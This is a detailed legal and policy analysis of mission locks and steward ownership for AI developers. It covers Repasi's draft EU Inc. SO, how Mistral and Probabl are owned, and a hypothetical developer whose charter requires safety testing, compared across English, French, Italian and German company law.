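René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, wrote the request. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopted it on 11 December 2025, and Agence Europe's *MEPs set out their vision for 28th business regime* gives the proposed company's name as *Societas Europaea Unificata*, or S.EU. The resolution, which the full Parliament approved on 20 January 2026, asked for an optional steward-owned version. Parliament's press release, *EU competitiveness*, mentions distributing profits under contracts limited in time or amount.

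The Commission published its own proposal on 18 March. It would let founders register an EU Inc. online within 48 hours for at most €100, and every member state would recognise the company. The proposal had no steward-owned version, although 158 people working in social and environmental finance had asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to include elements of one.

Repasi, who leads Parliament's work on the proposal, restored the option. His *Draft Report* (2026), published on 29 June, proposed an "EU Inc. SO", short for steward-owned, as an optional form open to any founder. The people and organisations he lists as having given him input include Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum, the Sustainable Finance Lab, Matthijs de Jongh of Erasmus University in Rotterdam, and Anne Sanders, who co-wrote the German drafts.

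An AI developer could use the form, since software is not among the seven kinds of business from which Repasi wants to bar EU Inc. companies. He sees little innovation in those seven, which include construction, meat processing and road haulage, and a high risk that employers will evade labour law.

### Steward shares and economic shares

Most of the rules are in two new articles, 8a and 8b. Article 8a divides the company's shares into two kinds.

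| | Steward share | Economic share |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Decides everything the general meeting decides | None, except on changes to the class's own rights |
| Profits | None | Dividends and other payments |
| Price when sold | At most what the company first received for it | No cap in article 8a |
| Redemption by the company | Not possible | Always possible once agreed conditions are met |

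Every EU Inc. SO must have steward shares. It may also issue economic shares, or finance itself entirely from loans and its own profits. Nobody may hold both kinds of share, and the ban extends to related parties, such as a steward's close relatives or a company the steward controls. An investor therefore cannot buy votes through a subsidiary, and a founder who keeps the votes cannot give the profit rights to a spouse.

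Stewards may work for the company or do business with it on ordinary commercial terms, for no more than the market rate. In the AI industry, this limit may not restrict pay much, because leading researchers can earn very high salaries. A court would have to decide when a bonus tied to profits had become a disguised dividend.

The rules would also affect how a developer pays its other staff. Start-ups often offer shares to employees who accept a lower salary. In an EU Inc. SO an engineer could own economic shares or vote as a steward, but not both. Repasi also proposes an employee share plan under which the company may not exclude voting rights on shares it gives its staff, but he does not explain how this fits with non-voting economic shares.

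Investors leave through redemption, in which the company buys back their shares and cancels them. New paragraphs in article 76 require the charter to include at least one objective trigger for redemption, which can be a date or the point at which investors have received a chosen multiple of what they paid in. Suppose investors pay €200 million for economic shares with a multiple of three. Once they have received €600 million, the company may redeem the shares on the terms in its charter and keep all later profits.

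The draft sets no upper limit on the multiple founders can agree to, so an EU Inc. SO does not necessarily have an asset lock in the sense of the GmgV or the British community interest company. People with voting rights cannot take the company's wealth, but those without them may take as much as the charter allows.

### How the lock would hold

Under article 8a, stewards have no authority to change the charter in a way that would remove or materially weaken the separation of votes from profits. A resolution, share transfer or merger with that effect would be invalid to that extent, and the business register would have to refuse to record it. This protection is stronger than entrenchment in the UK, where all the members together can delete an entrenched clause.

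According to a recital (an introductory paragraph explaining an EU law's aims), the lock's permanence should also come from the regulation, the charter and the company's registration, not from a third party's veto share. An EU Inc. SO would therefore be unaffected if the foundation in the German arrangement failed, lost interest or consented to a sale.

An EU Inc. SO could never become an ordinary EU Inc. It could merge, divide or convert into another kind of company, at home or abroad, only if the resulting company separated votes from profits in a comparable way. The Commission would publish a list of suitable national forms. The GmgV would be an obvious candidate for the list if Germany introduced it.

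Article 8b provides for supervision through an annual stewardship compliance report, which the board must approve. The report must name the stewards and set out payments to investors, transactions with stewards, share transfers and any suspected breach. An independent professional must review it. Companies that need a financial audit can use the same auditor. The report and the reviewer's statement then go to the business register, where anyone can read them.

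The company, any steward and any holder of economic shares could go to court over a breach, however few shares they owned. The charter could extend that right to others, such as a university. Member states could extend it to employees, creditors, public authorities and associations that promote responsible business. Remedies would include cancelling a decision, suspending a steward's votes and making stewards or directors return assets.

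These provisions set out more thoroughly than Delaware's statute who checks compliance and who can sue. Repasi also wants the Commission to publish a model charter for an EU Inc. SO, and founders who used it could register within two working days for €100. Setting up a foundation is far more expensive and takes much longer.

The lock would be permanent in the sense that the company could not remove it, but the EU could amend or repeal the regulation. Repasi himself doubts that the Commission has chosen the right legal basis for EU Inc. The Commission relies only on article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a general power to harmonise laws for the single market, which lets governments decide by majority. Repasi argues that a more specific article on company law should come first and that the Commission has not explained why it does not. He left the legal basis unchanged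 for lack of time. If the EU's Court of Justice later agreed with him, companies that had relied on the regulation would be in an awkward position.

### What happens to the mission

The draft protects a company's mission less well than it protects the separation of votes from profits. Stewards must act in the company's best interests, "with due regard to the company's purpose". Like the duty to have regard in section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, this leaves them a lot of room to decide against the purpose. More importantly, article 8a does not stop the stewards from changing the purpose. The annual report and the special right to sue concern only the separation of votes from profits.

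In a hypothetical case, ten engineers start an AI developer as an EU Inc. SO and pay €1,000 each for their steward shares. The company's charter requires an outside safety test before every major release. Investors provide €200 million. Some years later, a large technology company offers €5 billion for the business because it wants to release the models faster.

The technology company might first try to acquire the votes. A steward could accept no more than €1,000 for a share, which removes the usual reason to sell. But unlike the German draft, Repasi's draft does not require stewards to be people or asset-locked organisations. If the engineers agreed, the technology company could become the only steward for €10,000, provided neither it nor any related party held economic shares. It could then drop the safety tests or slow down a competitor, although it could not collect dividends or buy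 the developer's technology below the market rate.

The buyer could also purchase the models, contracts and computers from the developer, and the engineers could approve the sale. Article 8a would probably not prevent the sale as long as the €5 billion went to the company, because votes and profits would remain as separate as before. The draft also lets an EU Inc. SO move its business into a wholly owned ordinary subsidiary, which it could then sell. The engineers would receive none of the price, but the buyer might offer them attractive jobs.

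Suppose the investors' economic shares entitle them to at most €600 million, and they have not received any of it. After paying them, the developer would have €4.4 billion and no business. The stewards could use the money to start another laboratory. If they closed the company instead, they could not keep the money. Unlike the GmgV draft, the articles on EU Inc. SO do not specify who would receive it, and this omission could cause expensive litigation.

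A founder could use the charter to close most of these gaps. The charter could give a safety institute a veto over changes to the purpose clause and sales of the main assets, limit who may become a steward, and name a charity to receive any surplus. The mission would then depend on an outside guardian again, although the separation of votes from profits would not.

The table compares the two proposals.

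| | GmgV (academic draft, 2024) | EU Inc. SO (Repasi's draft, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hold the votes | People and asset-locked organisations | Anyone without economic rights in the company |
| Outside investors | Loans and contractual profit rights | Loans and redeemable shares without votes |
| Supervision | Outside association | Independent review and public report |
| Can members remove the lock? | No | No |
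| Surplus on closing | Another GmgV or a charitable foundation | Not specified beyond investors' rights |
| Locks the mission? | No | No |

The draft also contains errors that lawyers could easily fix. Several cross-references point to the wrong paragraph, including the one to the price cap on steward shares, and the same article states the ban on becoming an ordinary EU Inc. twice.

### The Commission's objection

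In July a Commission representative told the Legal Affairs Committee that steward ownership had "clear merits in itself" but did not fit a proposal meant to attract investment and give investors credible ways out. The representative also considered a permanent form with a more rigid structure fundamentally different from the simple, flexible EU Inc., as Pioneers Post reports.

The point about exits is fairly strong for young technology companies. The investors who pay €200 million and may receive €600 million would earn about 23% a year if the company paid them €50 million a year for twelve years, starting after one year. That would satisfy most investors. But a young AI developer usually makes losses. If the payments start only in the sixth year, the return falls to about 11% a year and the last payment arrives after seventeen years. Venture capital funds typically have to return their investors'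 money in about ten years. They also lose money on many of their companies, so they need the successful ones to return far more than three times the investment.

A fund could sell its economic shares to a more patient investor, though the cap would limit the price. Investors can normally also sell after a stock market listing, but Repasi's report would bar every EU Inc. from having its shares traded on an exchange or similar platform. The Commission's text would have allowed trading under certain conditions. The ban weakens the case for Repasi's proposed steward-owned company, because investors without votes would particularly value being able to sell this way. It would also prevent any EU Inc. from raising money as Anthropic did in its public offering.

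The objection is weaker as a reason to deny founders the choice. Investors who dislike EU Inc. SO can invest in an ordinary EU Inc., and founders who expect to need venture capital can avoid the SO form. Repasi argued in July that the option only adds to founders' freedom. The Commission would have a better argument if the option complicated the ordinary form or delayed the law. Complication seems unlikely, because most of the steward rules apply only to companies that choose them. Delay was a real risk, although the proposal soon ran into larger disputes.

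### Workers' rights and the calls to withdraw

The main political dispute about EU Inc. is over workers' right to elect board members. In Germany and many other member states, employees of larger companies can elect some of the board. The Commission wants a newly founded EU Inc. to follow the rules of the country where it registers. A company could then register in a country without such rights while employing most of its staff in Germany. Repasi wants the rules of the country where employees work to apply, and generally the most generous rules if more than one country's could apply.

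Trade unions thought the Commission's text was dangerous, and Agence Europe reported on 23 June that the European Trade Union Confederation had asked the Commission to withdraw it. Repasi's draft, published six days later, addressed many of the unions' concerns but divided the committee. The draft was only a starting point for negotiation, and the law firm Loyens & Loeff, in its summary *The EU Inc. The European Parliament sets out its position*, expected further changes before Parliament adopted its position in October.

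Parliament does not seem to have adopted EU Inc. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service, has no heading for it in the summary of the late October session. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) mentions no vote on it in the summary of the late November session. On 27 October, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported obstacles that made adoption by the end of the year difficult. The next day, Euronews published another article on whether workers' rights were really killing the plan.

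The governments moved faster, adopting their negotiating position on 23 October (Council of the EU, *EU Inc*, 2026). According to *Europe's EU Inc. Runs Into Trouble* (Bologa, 2026), they weakened the Commission's proposal by removing the single European register, rejecting the simpler bankruptcy rules and letting national authorities challenge a company's choice of where to register. They also restricted the favourable tax treatment of staff share options to companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual revenue below €150 million.

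These changes angered the entrepreneurs who had campaigned for EU Inc. In November, at the Slush start-up conference in Helsinki, two campaigns with more than 26,000 signatories asked von der Leyen to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the remaining text gave companies too little freedom and had little practical value. Unions had already called for its withdrawal because they thought the original version gave companies too much freedom.

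The dispute leaves the steward-owned option with few powerful supporters. The European Ownership coalition is small compared with the start-up campaigns, which mainly want quick registration and easy investment. The unions have more urgent concerns, although Repasi has tried to present steward ownership and workers' rights as parts of the same agenda for a social Europe. He warned in his report that two earlier proposals for common European company forms had failed, largely because they neglected social protection.

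Repasi's draft is the only current legislative text known to contain EU Inc. SO, and it represents his position rather than Parliament's. The Commission left the option out of its proposal and later spoke against it, and there is no sign that governments added it to the Council's text. To become law, the option would have to pass votes in the committee and the full Parliament, and then be accepted in negotiations with governments that have no evident interest in it. If the Commission withdraws the proposal, Repasi's amendments will lapse, and supporters will have to persuade the Commission to include the option in a new proposal.

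## AI developers incorporated in Europe, 2023 to 2026

Mistral AI, a Paris company, is Europe's best-funded independent developer of large language models. It states a mission on its website but uses an ordinary legal form, and it has published nothing to suggest that the mission binds later owners. Probabl, a much smaller Paris company that maintains machine-learning software, is apparently a *société à mission*. European non-profits and foundation-owned companies also work on AI, but with far less money than Mistral.

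### Mistral began with an idea for a non-profit

In the summer of 2022, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, head of the French health insurer Alan, worried that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. Fortune (2025) reports that he gave the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page document arguing for an AI non-profit backed by the French state. He then began working with Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, and two Meta engineers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, and the four dropped the non-profit idea.

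Mistral's founders started the company on 28 April 2023. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* dates the first employee to 5 June and the first funding round to 13 June. That round raised €105 million, according to the company's law firm, Orrick (2026). The founders therefore had about six weeks to put a mission into the charter before large investors arrived. That was less time than DeepMind's founders had, since they ran their company for years before selling it to Google, but a lawyer needs only a few days to draft such a clause.

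Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company (SAS) with a share capital of €15,000, according to its *Legal notice*. This figure is only the nominal value of the shares and bears little relation to what investors paid for them. French start-ups like the SAS because the law leaves most of its internal rules to the charter. Founders can create shares with several votes or none, make every sale of shares subject to the company's approval, or ban sales for up to ten years. They could also give a foundation a veto share. An SAS can therefore have a strong mission lock if its charter includes one.

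Mistral's stated mission is to make the most advanced AI "open to all" and to work with others on the world's hardest problems. It does not mention its charter when stating this mission, and it does not call itself a société à mission there, in its legal notice, or in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced its latest funding round in September 2026. The main attraction of the status is that a company can show it to customers, partners and public institutions, as Service-Public.fr points out, so a company that had it would probably mention it. The omission is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that Mistral does not have the status. This can be checked in Mistral's charter, which anyone can obtain from the commercial court, and in the companies register, where a société à mission must declare its status.

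### Who controls Mistral?

The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories use, became a major shareholder in Mistral in September 2025. ASML (2025) said it was investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and would take a seat on its strategic committee, with an advisory role. Mistral said its founders together kept majority control, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. The year before, according to cafetech's *Mistral AI au sommet de la French Tech*, Mensch had said that the company remained entirely under its founders' control, although US venture capital funds had supplied most of the money.

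Mistral's three founders could not have had a majority of the votes if each of their shares carried one vote. Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025) put each founder's stake at 8% or more after the ASML round. It estimated that each founder was worth $1.1 billion when the company was worth $13.7 billion, which suggests that each stake was not much above 8% and that together they would have owned about 24%.

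With four votes per share against one for other shareholders, the founders' 24% stake would outvote the remaining 76% by 96 to 76. The September 2026 round raised €3 billion at a valuation of just over €21 billion. If all of this paid for new shares and the founders neither bought nor sold any, their stake fell to about 21%. Four votes per share would still give them a majority of about 51%.

Mistral may have used a different arrangement. Its "founders" could include Samuelian-Werve and the other early advisers, who also became large shareholders. Alternatively, the three founders could have an agreement with friendly investors, or a right to appoint most of the board. How long their control lasts would depend on the arrangement, since extra votes may disappear when a founder sells and an agreement usually ends on a set date. In announcing the September round, Mistral named 23 investors,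 including Samsung, BlackRock and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, but did not mention control.

Founder control protects a company from a hostile buyer, but the mission is still at risk if the founders change their minds, fall out or receive an attractive offer for the company. A foundation with a veto share would also have to agree to a sale or a change of mission.

### Independence, openness and the state

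On 12 May 2026 Mensch testified under oath before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), contains the fullest public account of how Mistral's leadership sees its purpose. Asked whether Americans could buy the company tomorrow, Mensch replied that venture capital firms held less than 30% of it and that Mistral turned down offers. He said the company's mission was to remain independent, eventually list its shares, and provide an alternative, and that a company that sells itself has in some sense failed.

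Independent ownership differs from the mission on the website, which is about openness, or who can use Mistral's models. A listed, fully independent Mistral could stop publishing models altogether. It has already made exceptions to openness, such as in February 2024, when it launched Mistral Large, its best model at the time, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. "Open to all" is loose enough to cover paid access, so a verifier under the French mission law would have struggled to decide whether this launch met the objective.

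A stock market listing could also make it harder for Mistral to stay independent. An SAS cannot list its shares, so Mistral would first have to become a *société anonyme*, the usual form for listed French companies. Since 2024 French law has let newly listed companies keep shares with extra votes, but only for a limited number of years. After that, a bidder could win control by persuading enough shareholders to sell.

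The strongest protection of Mistral's independence may come from outside the company. France screens foreign investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, and can stop a non-European buyer from taking control. After reports that Apple was interested in Mistral, a member of parliament asked the government how it would prevent a foreign takeover. In the same question, published by the Assemblée nationale, she asked whether it would make state support conditional on national control. Mensch estimated at the hearing that public customers provided about 20% of Mistral's software revenue. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, the company's head of public affairs, wanted EU rules to favour European suppliers in public contracts and to require checks that no foreign entity controls them. Such rules would give Mistral a commercial reason to refuse a foreign buyer.

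They would protect its nationality, though, and a French buyer with no interest in open models would satisfy them perfectly well.

### Should a company set its own ethical limits?

Philippe Latombe, who chairs the inquiry, asked Mensch what ethical limits Mistral had set itself, and mentioned Anthropic's dispute with the US military. Mensch answered that a company has no legitimacy to define the ethical framework for its technology. Mistral works within export controls and other rules made by democratic institutions. It advises the French armed forces on how reliable its tools are, but does not claim a right to decide how the forces use those tools.

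This is a principled reason for not having a mission lock, and it appears to be the only one that a European developer of this size has given in public. It has some merit, because nobody elected Anthropic's trustees, and the boards of most Danish enterprise foundations choose their own successors. If such people could overrule a government on defence, voters would have no way to remove them.

The argument is weaker for decisions that the law leaves open. Often no statute determines whether a developer should publish a model's weights or spend another month testing it. Someone at the company will make that decision with or without a purpose clause. The clause would specify whose interests to put first, without giving that person any new power over the public.

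A company that leaves its ethics to lawmakers also has an interest in how strict the laws are. At the same hearing, Mensch complained that European rules on data, copyright and AI overlap and occupy a compliance team of five. He asked mainly for simpler and more uniform rules, which is consistent with deferring to them. But if the law also became weaker, nothing in Mistral's position would compensate for it.

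Mensch described some voluntary work. About ten designers study how to keep people alert when an AI system helps them decide, because people tend to think less as the machine does more. Another team works on security and safety. A later chief executive could reverse these management choices without asking the shareholders.

### Probabl

Probabl exists because of scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools that researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, released in 2010. Users have downloaded it about 2.5 billion times, according to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan’s AI raises €13m seed* (2025). Banks and retailers use it to make predictions from their data. Probabl is an AI developer in a broader sense than Mistral, because scikit-learn is not a chatbot or a large language model.

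Scikit-learn's free licence made it popular but also hard to fund. Varoquaux, an Inria researcher who co-founded Probabl, describes more than ten years of grants and sponsorship. The French government then offered tens of millions of euros to build a lasting set of open data-science tools around the library, but it wanted a plan for sustaining them and backing from private investors. The researchers brought in Yann Lechelle, an experienced technology entrepreneur, and Inria spun off Probabl in 2023.

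Sifted describes Probabl as "legally" mission-driven, and scikit-learn's *Institutional support* page says that Inria spun it off as a mission-driven company. In France these words normally mean a société à mission, so Probabl very probably is one, and its charter would show whether it is. If Probabl declared the status when it launched, its first outside verification should have happened by late 2025 or early 2026, and the verifier's opinion should be on its website.

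Probabl defines its mission as developing, maintaining and sustaining a complete suite of open-source tools. This mission is much easier to verify than Mistral's, because an outsider can look up whether the code is still free, how often new versions appear and how many people work on the tools.

Varoquaux explains that Lechelle also split Probabl's shares and board between three electoral colleges, which represent outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions. The aim was a balance of power that would keep the company to its mission as it raised money. The French mission law does not require this protection. The state and Inria are both shareholders.

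How well this works depends on the voting rules, which Varoquaux does not give. If each college had a third of the votes and a charter amendment needed two thirds, the investors and the public institutions could delete the mission even if everyone who works there objected. If an amendment needed the consent of all three colleges, each would in effect have a veto share, and buying out the investors would not be enough to change the mission.

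The public institutions have advantages as guardians because they do not need a profit and have a stated interest in keeping the software available. But France's interest is technological autonomy, especially for sensitive data, and a future government could decide that a library anyone in the world can use does little to achieve it. A foundation whose fixed purpose is open-source software would be more predictable.

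Varoquaux is a founder and shareholder of Probabl, so he has a personal interest in presenting its structure favourably. That interest seems small, because he is a civil servant who spends 10% of his time on Probabl, draws his whole salary from Inria and has one of the smallest founder's stakes.

### What a licence can protect

Scikit-learn's licence may protect the library better than Probabl's charter does. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and a new owner of Probabl could not withdraw the licence from versions already published. If that owner restricted future versions, the library's other contributors could continue from the last free one. Scikit-learn remains a community project, and Probabl operates its brand.

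Lechelle told Sifted that Probabl would not change the licence. But all of Inria's core maintainers joined the company, so even if the licence stayed the same, a less committed owner could move them to paid products and neglect the free library. Probabl's first premium product, Skore, helps companies manage their data scientists' work. Varoquaux writes that paid features will be ones that open-source developers normally ignore, such as access control, so that the company still gains from making scikit-learn as complete as possible. The colleges and the mission could influence decisions about which features are free and which are paid.

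Mistral has published the weights of some models under open licences, and no later owner can take those models back from people who have copies. But the licences cover only models already released, and a model a few years old is worth much less than a software library of the same age. They also protect only one kind of mission. A developer whose purpose was to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands would want to be able to withdraw them, which is permanently impossible once the weights are published.

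The table compares Mistral and Probabl on the five questions about legal forms. Its entries are based on the assumptions that Mistral's charter has no special clause and that Probabl is a société à mission.

| | Mistral | Probabl |
|---|---|---|
| What the charter commits it to | Its business | Open-source tools for data science |
| What directors must do | Consider social and environmental effects | The same, and respect the charter's objectives |
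| Who checks | Nobody, as regards the mission | A committee or officer, and an accredited verifier |
| Who can go to court | The company and its shareholders | They can, and any interested person can challenge use of the name |
| How the commitment can end | Management changes its mind | Shareholders amend the charter, subject to any rights of the colleges |

### Non-profits and foundation-owned companies

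In November 2023, Xavier Niel's company Iliad, the shipping group CMA CGM and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced Kyutai, a non-profit research laboratory in Paris, with almost €300 million in funding. Kyutai publishes its models, including one that holds spoken conversations. It has no shares, so nobody can buy it, but it also cannot raise money by selling them when the donations run out. In 2025 some of its researchers started Gradium, a company funded by venture capital that sells voice models. Kyutai's purpose did not stop them from leaving, just as the OpenAI non-profit's powers were of little use to it once employees threatened to quit.

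LAION, which publishes large collections of links to images with captions, is a non-profit association registered in Germany. An association has members instead of shareholders. Under the German Civil Code, every member must consent to a change of the association's purpose unless its charter provides otherwise, which is an unusually strong default. The rule protects LAION's purpose but does not restrict how others use its data. Stability AI used the data to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and commercial developers have earned far more from the data than LAION has.

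Two companies better known for other products use foundations to restrict their ownership or voting. The search engine Ecosia gave a foundation a veto share in 2018, and the Swiss e-mail provider Proton made a foundation its main shareholder in 2024. Both offer AI assistants, but neither became a large-scale model developer. Proton's assistant, Lumo, launched in 2025 using open models from other developers, including Mistral. A company that protects its mission this way can sell AI services without paying for frontier research, but it depends on which models conventionally owned developers choose to release.

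### How much each has to spend

Mistral had raised nearly €1 billion in equity by June 2024. The two rounds since then have brought its total to about €5.7 billion. Probabl has raised €18.5 million altogether.

| | Form | Funds | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Ordinary SAS | About €5.7 billion in equity | Large models and data centres |
| Kyutai | Non-profit | Almost €300 million pledged at launch | Research models, mainly for speech |
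| Probabl | Apparently a société à mission | €18.5 million | Software library and related tools |

Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral would spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of Probabl's entire funding in about a week and of Kyutai's original pledge in less than four months. Mistral also wants a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029. Mensch estimates that building one gigawatt takes $50 billion over five years, several times the total Mistral has raised.

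These differences in funding partly reflect the organisations' aims. Maintaining a software library takes good programmers, not thousands of graphics chips, so Probabl might not need €5 billion. Comparing funds therefore cannot show that its legal form constrained it.

### Costs, investors or lack of interest?

A developer like Mistral has good reason to avoid a strict asset lock, because it needs investors to cover its computing costs. A company limited by guarantee could not have sold shares to ASML or Samsung, and a community interest company could not have offered them much of a return. But the need for investors does not explain why Mistral is apparently not a société à mission, because that status lets investors keep their votes, dividends and gains on their shares. Anthropic has raised far more than Mistral as a public benefit corporation, which also has no asset lock.

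Cost is a weaker justification, even for avoiding asset locks, when the money pays for data centres. Mensch estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 billion a year and could earn about $20 billion. He said a company that knows who will buy its computing can borrow to build it. Lenders need neither votes nor an unlimited share of the profits, so a steward-owned company with long customer contracts could in principle do the same. It would still need risk capital for the research that makes customers want its models, and lenders usually want some equity beneath their loans. The amount needed for these is less than $50 billion but still very large.

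Investors' demands are a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Lechelle found private investors hard to convince, but he said they objected to sharing ownership with the government, which they expected to be politically complicated. He did not say that the mission itself put them off. Nobody has reported that an investor in Mistral refused a purpose clause, or that the founders proposed one. Samuelian-Werve recruited most of the early investors after the group had given up the non-profit idea. The founders may have guessed what investors would accept, in which case investors influenced them without making any demand.

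Some people have funded both forms. Niel and Schmidt backed Kyutai, and their investment vehicles, Kima Ventures and Hillspire, hold shares in Mistral. They were evidently willing to pay for research without a return, though in amounts far smaller than a commercial funding round.

Lack of interest seems the best explanation for why Mistral did not become a société à mission. The form would have been cheap to set up in the weeks before its first funding round, and Mensch has since argued that companies should not set ethical limits for public institutions. The goal he stresses most is independence from American technology, which depends more on loyal shareholders and a helpful government than on a purpose clause. Still, if Mistral had promised in its charter to publish the weights of every model, it could not have kept Mistral Large closed without risking its société à mission status. The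 freedom to close a profitable model may be worth a lot to a company that must fund the next one.

This evidence comes from very few cases. Mistral might have grown just as fast with a mission clause, and Probabl would likely be small without one. Ordinary shares do not guarantee success. Fortune reported in January 2025 that well-funded start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. In 2024 Aleph Alpha, an ordinary German GmbH and once a rival to Mistral, shifted from building large models towards helping organisations use AI.

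For a better test, a researcher could use the companies registers to list every European AI developer founded since 2023, read their charters, and compare companies that had similar founders and plans but different purpose clauses. It would also help to ask founders who considered and rejected a mission lock what their investors had told them, because a charter records only the clauses that were finally agreed.

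## The same dispute under each law in December 2026

Lantern is a hypothetical developer whose charter's only promise is not to release a model until an independent laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities. The founders hold 30% of the votes and investors hold 70%. Lantern is worth €1 billion and is not listed. Each share has one vote, and the charter contains no veto share or special majority. The tests take three months, a competitor is about to release a similar model, and the investors want to remove the promise.

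Lantern's promise is easier to enforce than most purpose clauses because the laboratory has either tested the model or it hasn't. Fleischer (2021), in *Corporate Purpose*, doubts that purpose clauses do much to control managers, because most are so vague that a board can justify almost any decision under them. One example is the energy company RWE's "Our energy for a sustainable life".

### Can the investors delete the promise?

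Shareholders with 70% of the votes can make the change in a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). They need a majority of all the votes and a board willing to propose the change, and their 70% is enough to elect such a board. They fail in an English company because a special resolution requires 75% of the votes cast. A community interest company (CIC) has the same 75% threshold, and the regulator must also approve a change to its objects.

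France has different rules for its two main kinds of share company. In a *société anonyme* (SA), the form that listed companies use, an amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast, according to French Business Law's *Article L225-96 of the French Commercial code*, so the investors win by about three percentage points. The founders probably could not have prevented this by requiring a higher majority in the charter, because the article lets a charter raise the quorum (the share of votes that must be present) but doesn't mention raising the majority. A veto for an outside body would probably fail too, because the article gives only the shareholders' meeting the power to amend the charter and overrides any clause to the contrary.

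The quorum is a quarter of the voting shares, or a fifth if the company has to call a second meeting. In a listed SA with passive shareholders, holders of about 13% of the votes (two thirds of a fifth) could therefore delete the mission.

In a simplified joint-stock company (SAS), the charter sets the majority. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, set a minimum in *Assemblée plénière — 15 novembre 2024* (2024). La Vierge's charter allowed a third of the votes to pass a resolution, and the company had treated a share issue as approved with 46% in favour and 54% against. The court annulled the vote because such a rule would let the same meeting adopt two contradictory decisions. An SAS must therefore require at least a majority of the votes cast, but it can also require 80% or unanimity. Lantern's founders win only if their charter requires more than 70%.

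A French developer whose charter requires a high voting majority would probably lose that requirement when it became an SA to list on the stock market, just as thousands of new shareholders arrived.

In Italy the investors win in both main forms. A joint-stock company (SpA) can amend its charter with the votes of more than half of its capital. If the first meeting falls short, a second can pass the amendment with the votes of two thirds of the capital represented there, as long as that is more than a third of the total capital. A private limited company (Srl) needs the votes of half of its capital. These are the default rules in the Civil Code, and the founders could have written higher majorities into either charter.

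A German GmbH needs three quarters of the votes cast, a notary and an entry in the commercial register. The investors are five percentage points short of the required majority.

### Does Germany require everyone's consent?

German law distinguishes a company's object, the business it carries on, from its purpose, the reason its members joined together. Changing the object requires the usual three-quarters majority, but lawyers generally hold that changing the purpose requires every member's consent.

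The second rule comes from section 33 of the Civil Code, which protects the purpose of associations such as LAION. According to VIBSS's *Änderung des Vereinszwecks*, a guide for sports clubs, even members who missed the meeting must consent to a change of purpose. The GmbH statute has no such rule. However, *Grundzüge des Kapitalgesellschaftsrecht* (Linardatos, 2026) explains that the association is the basic form of German company, so lawyers can use its rules to fill unintended gaps in company law.

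Lantern's promise is probably not part of its purpose in the legal sense. Fleischer writes that purpose in this sense distinguishes profit-making from non-profit aims, and has nothing to do with the purpose that managers put in mission statements. Lantern made money for its shareholders before the amendment and would do so afterwards. If it had been a charitable gGmbH and the investors had wanted to start paying dividends, one founder with a single share could have stopped them.

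The founders could still argue that they would never have joined a company that released untested models. A test that a Munich court set out in a dispute within an association might help them (LG München I, *Nichtigkeit einer in einer ordentlichen Mitgliederversammlung beschlossenen Satzungsänderung*, 2022). Under that test, a change of purpose is one that replaces the association's guiding idea, so that membership takes on a wholly different character which no member could have expected on joining. This might apply to a company whose charter says that it exists to make AI safe and sells models only to pay for that work. The founders of a commercial developer with one safety clause would find this harder to argue.

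The investors have 70% of the votes, so the founders can block the amendment without this argument. They would need it if the investors reached 75%.

Austria is stricter about changes to a company's object. According to JUSLINE's *§ 50 GmbHG*, an Austrian GmbH can amend most of its charter with three quarters of the votes, but changing the object takes a unanimous resolution unless the charter relaxes that rule. If Lantern's founders had set up in Vienna and described the business as "developing independently tested AI models", each of them could have vetoed a change to that description without needing a special clause in the charter.

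### A funding round can end the founders' block

The founders win in England, but a new share issue could later remove their power to block a special resolution. Suppose Lantern has 100 shares and issues 20 more at its current value to raise €200 million. English law normally gives existing shareholders the right to buy new shares in proportion to their holdings, so the founders can keep their 30% by buying six of them for €60 million. If they don't have the money and the investors buy all 20, the investors will hold 90 of 120 shares, exactly the 75% needed to pass a special resolution.

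Courts can intervene if the majority issues shares mainly to defeat a minority, but an AI developer nearly always has a genuine need for money. The founders are better placed in Germany, where issuing new GmbH shares amends the charter and so also takes three quarters of the votes, unless the charter already authorises the directors to issue them. But if the founders use that veto, they refuse money the company may need to survive. A blocking minority is therefore a poor mission lock for a company that has just started, though it becomes a reasonable one after the company has finished raising capital.

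### Italian founders may be able to leave with their money

A shareholder in an Italian company who votes against certain fundamental changes can withdraw and receive the value of the shares. For Lantern's founders that would be about €300 million. In an SpA, the other shareholders can buy the shares first, followed by outsiders. If nobody buys them, the company must use its reserves to do so. If its reserves are too small, it must reduce its capital or even dissolve. An Srl must complete the payment within 180 days. A developer that has spent its money on computing power might well prefer keeping the promise to funding such a withdrawal.

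Whether the founders have this right is uncertain. If Lantern is a *società benefit*, the promise is part of its object clause. But a change of object gives SpA shareholders a right to withdraw only if it allows a significant change in the company's activity, and Lantern will sell the same models as before. The founders have a better case if Lantern is an Srl, because the rule for that form refers only to a change of object. An unlisted company can settle the matter in advance by making the deletion of its mission a ground for withdrawal.

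The right entitles the founders to payment if they lose. Once they have taken the money, there may be nobody left inside the company who wants the tests, so the right works only as a deterrent.

### The directors release the model anyway

The investors might leave the charter unchanged and encourage the directors to ignore it. The founders then have to act before the release, because no court can recall copies of the model's weights once Lantern publishes them. If Lantern only sells access through its own servers, a court could still order it to stop.

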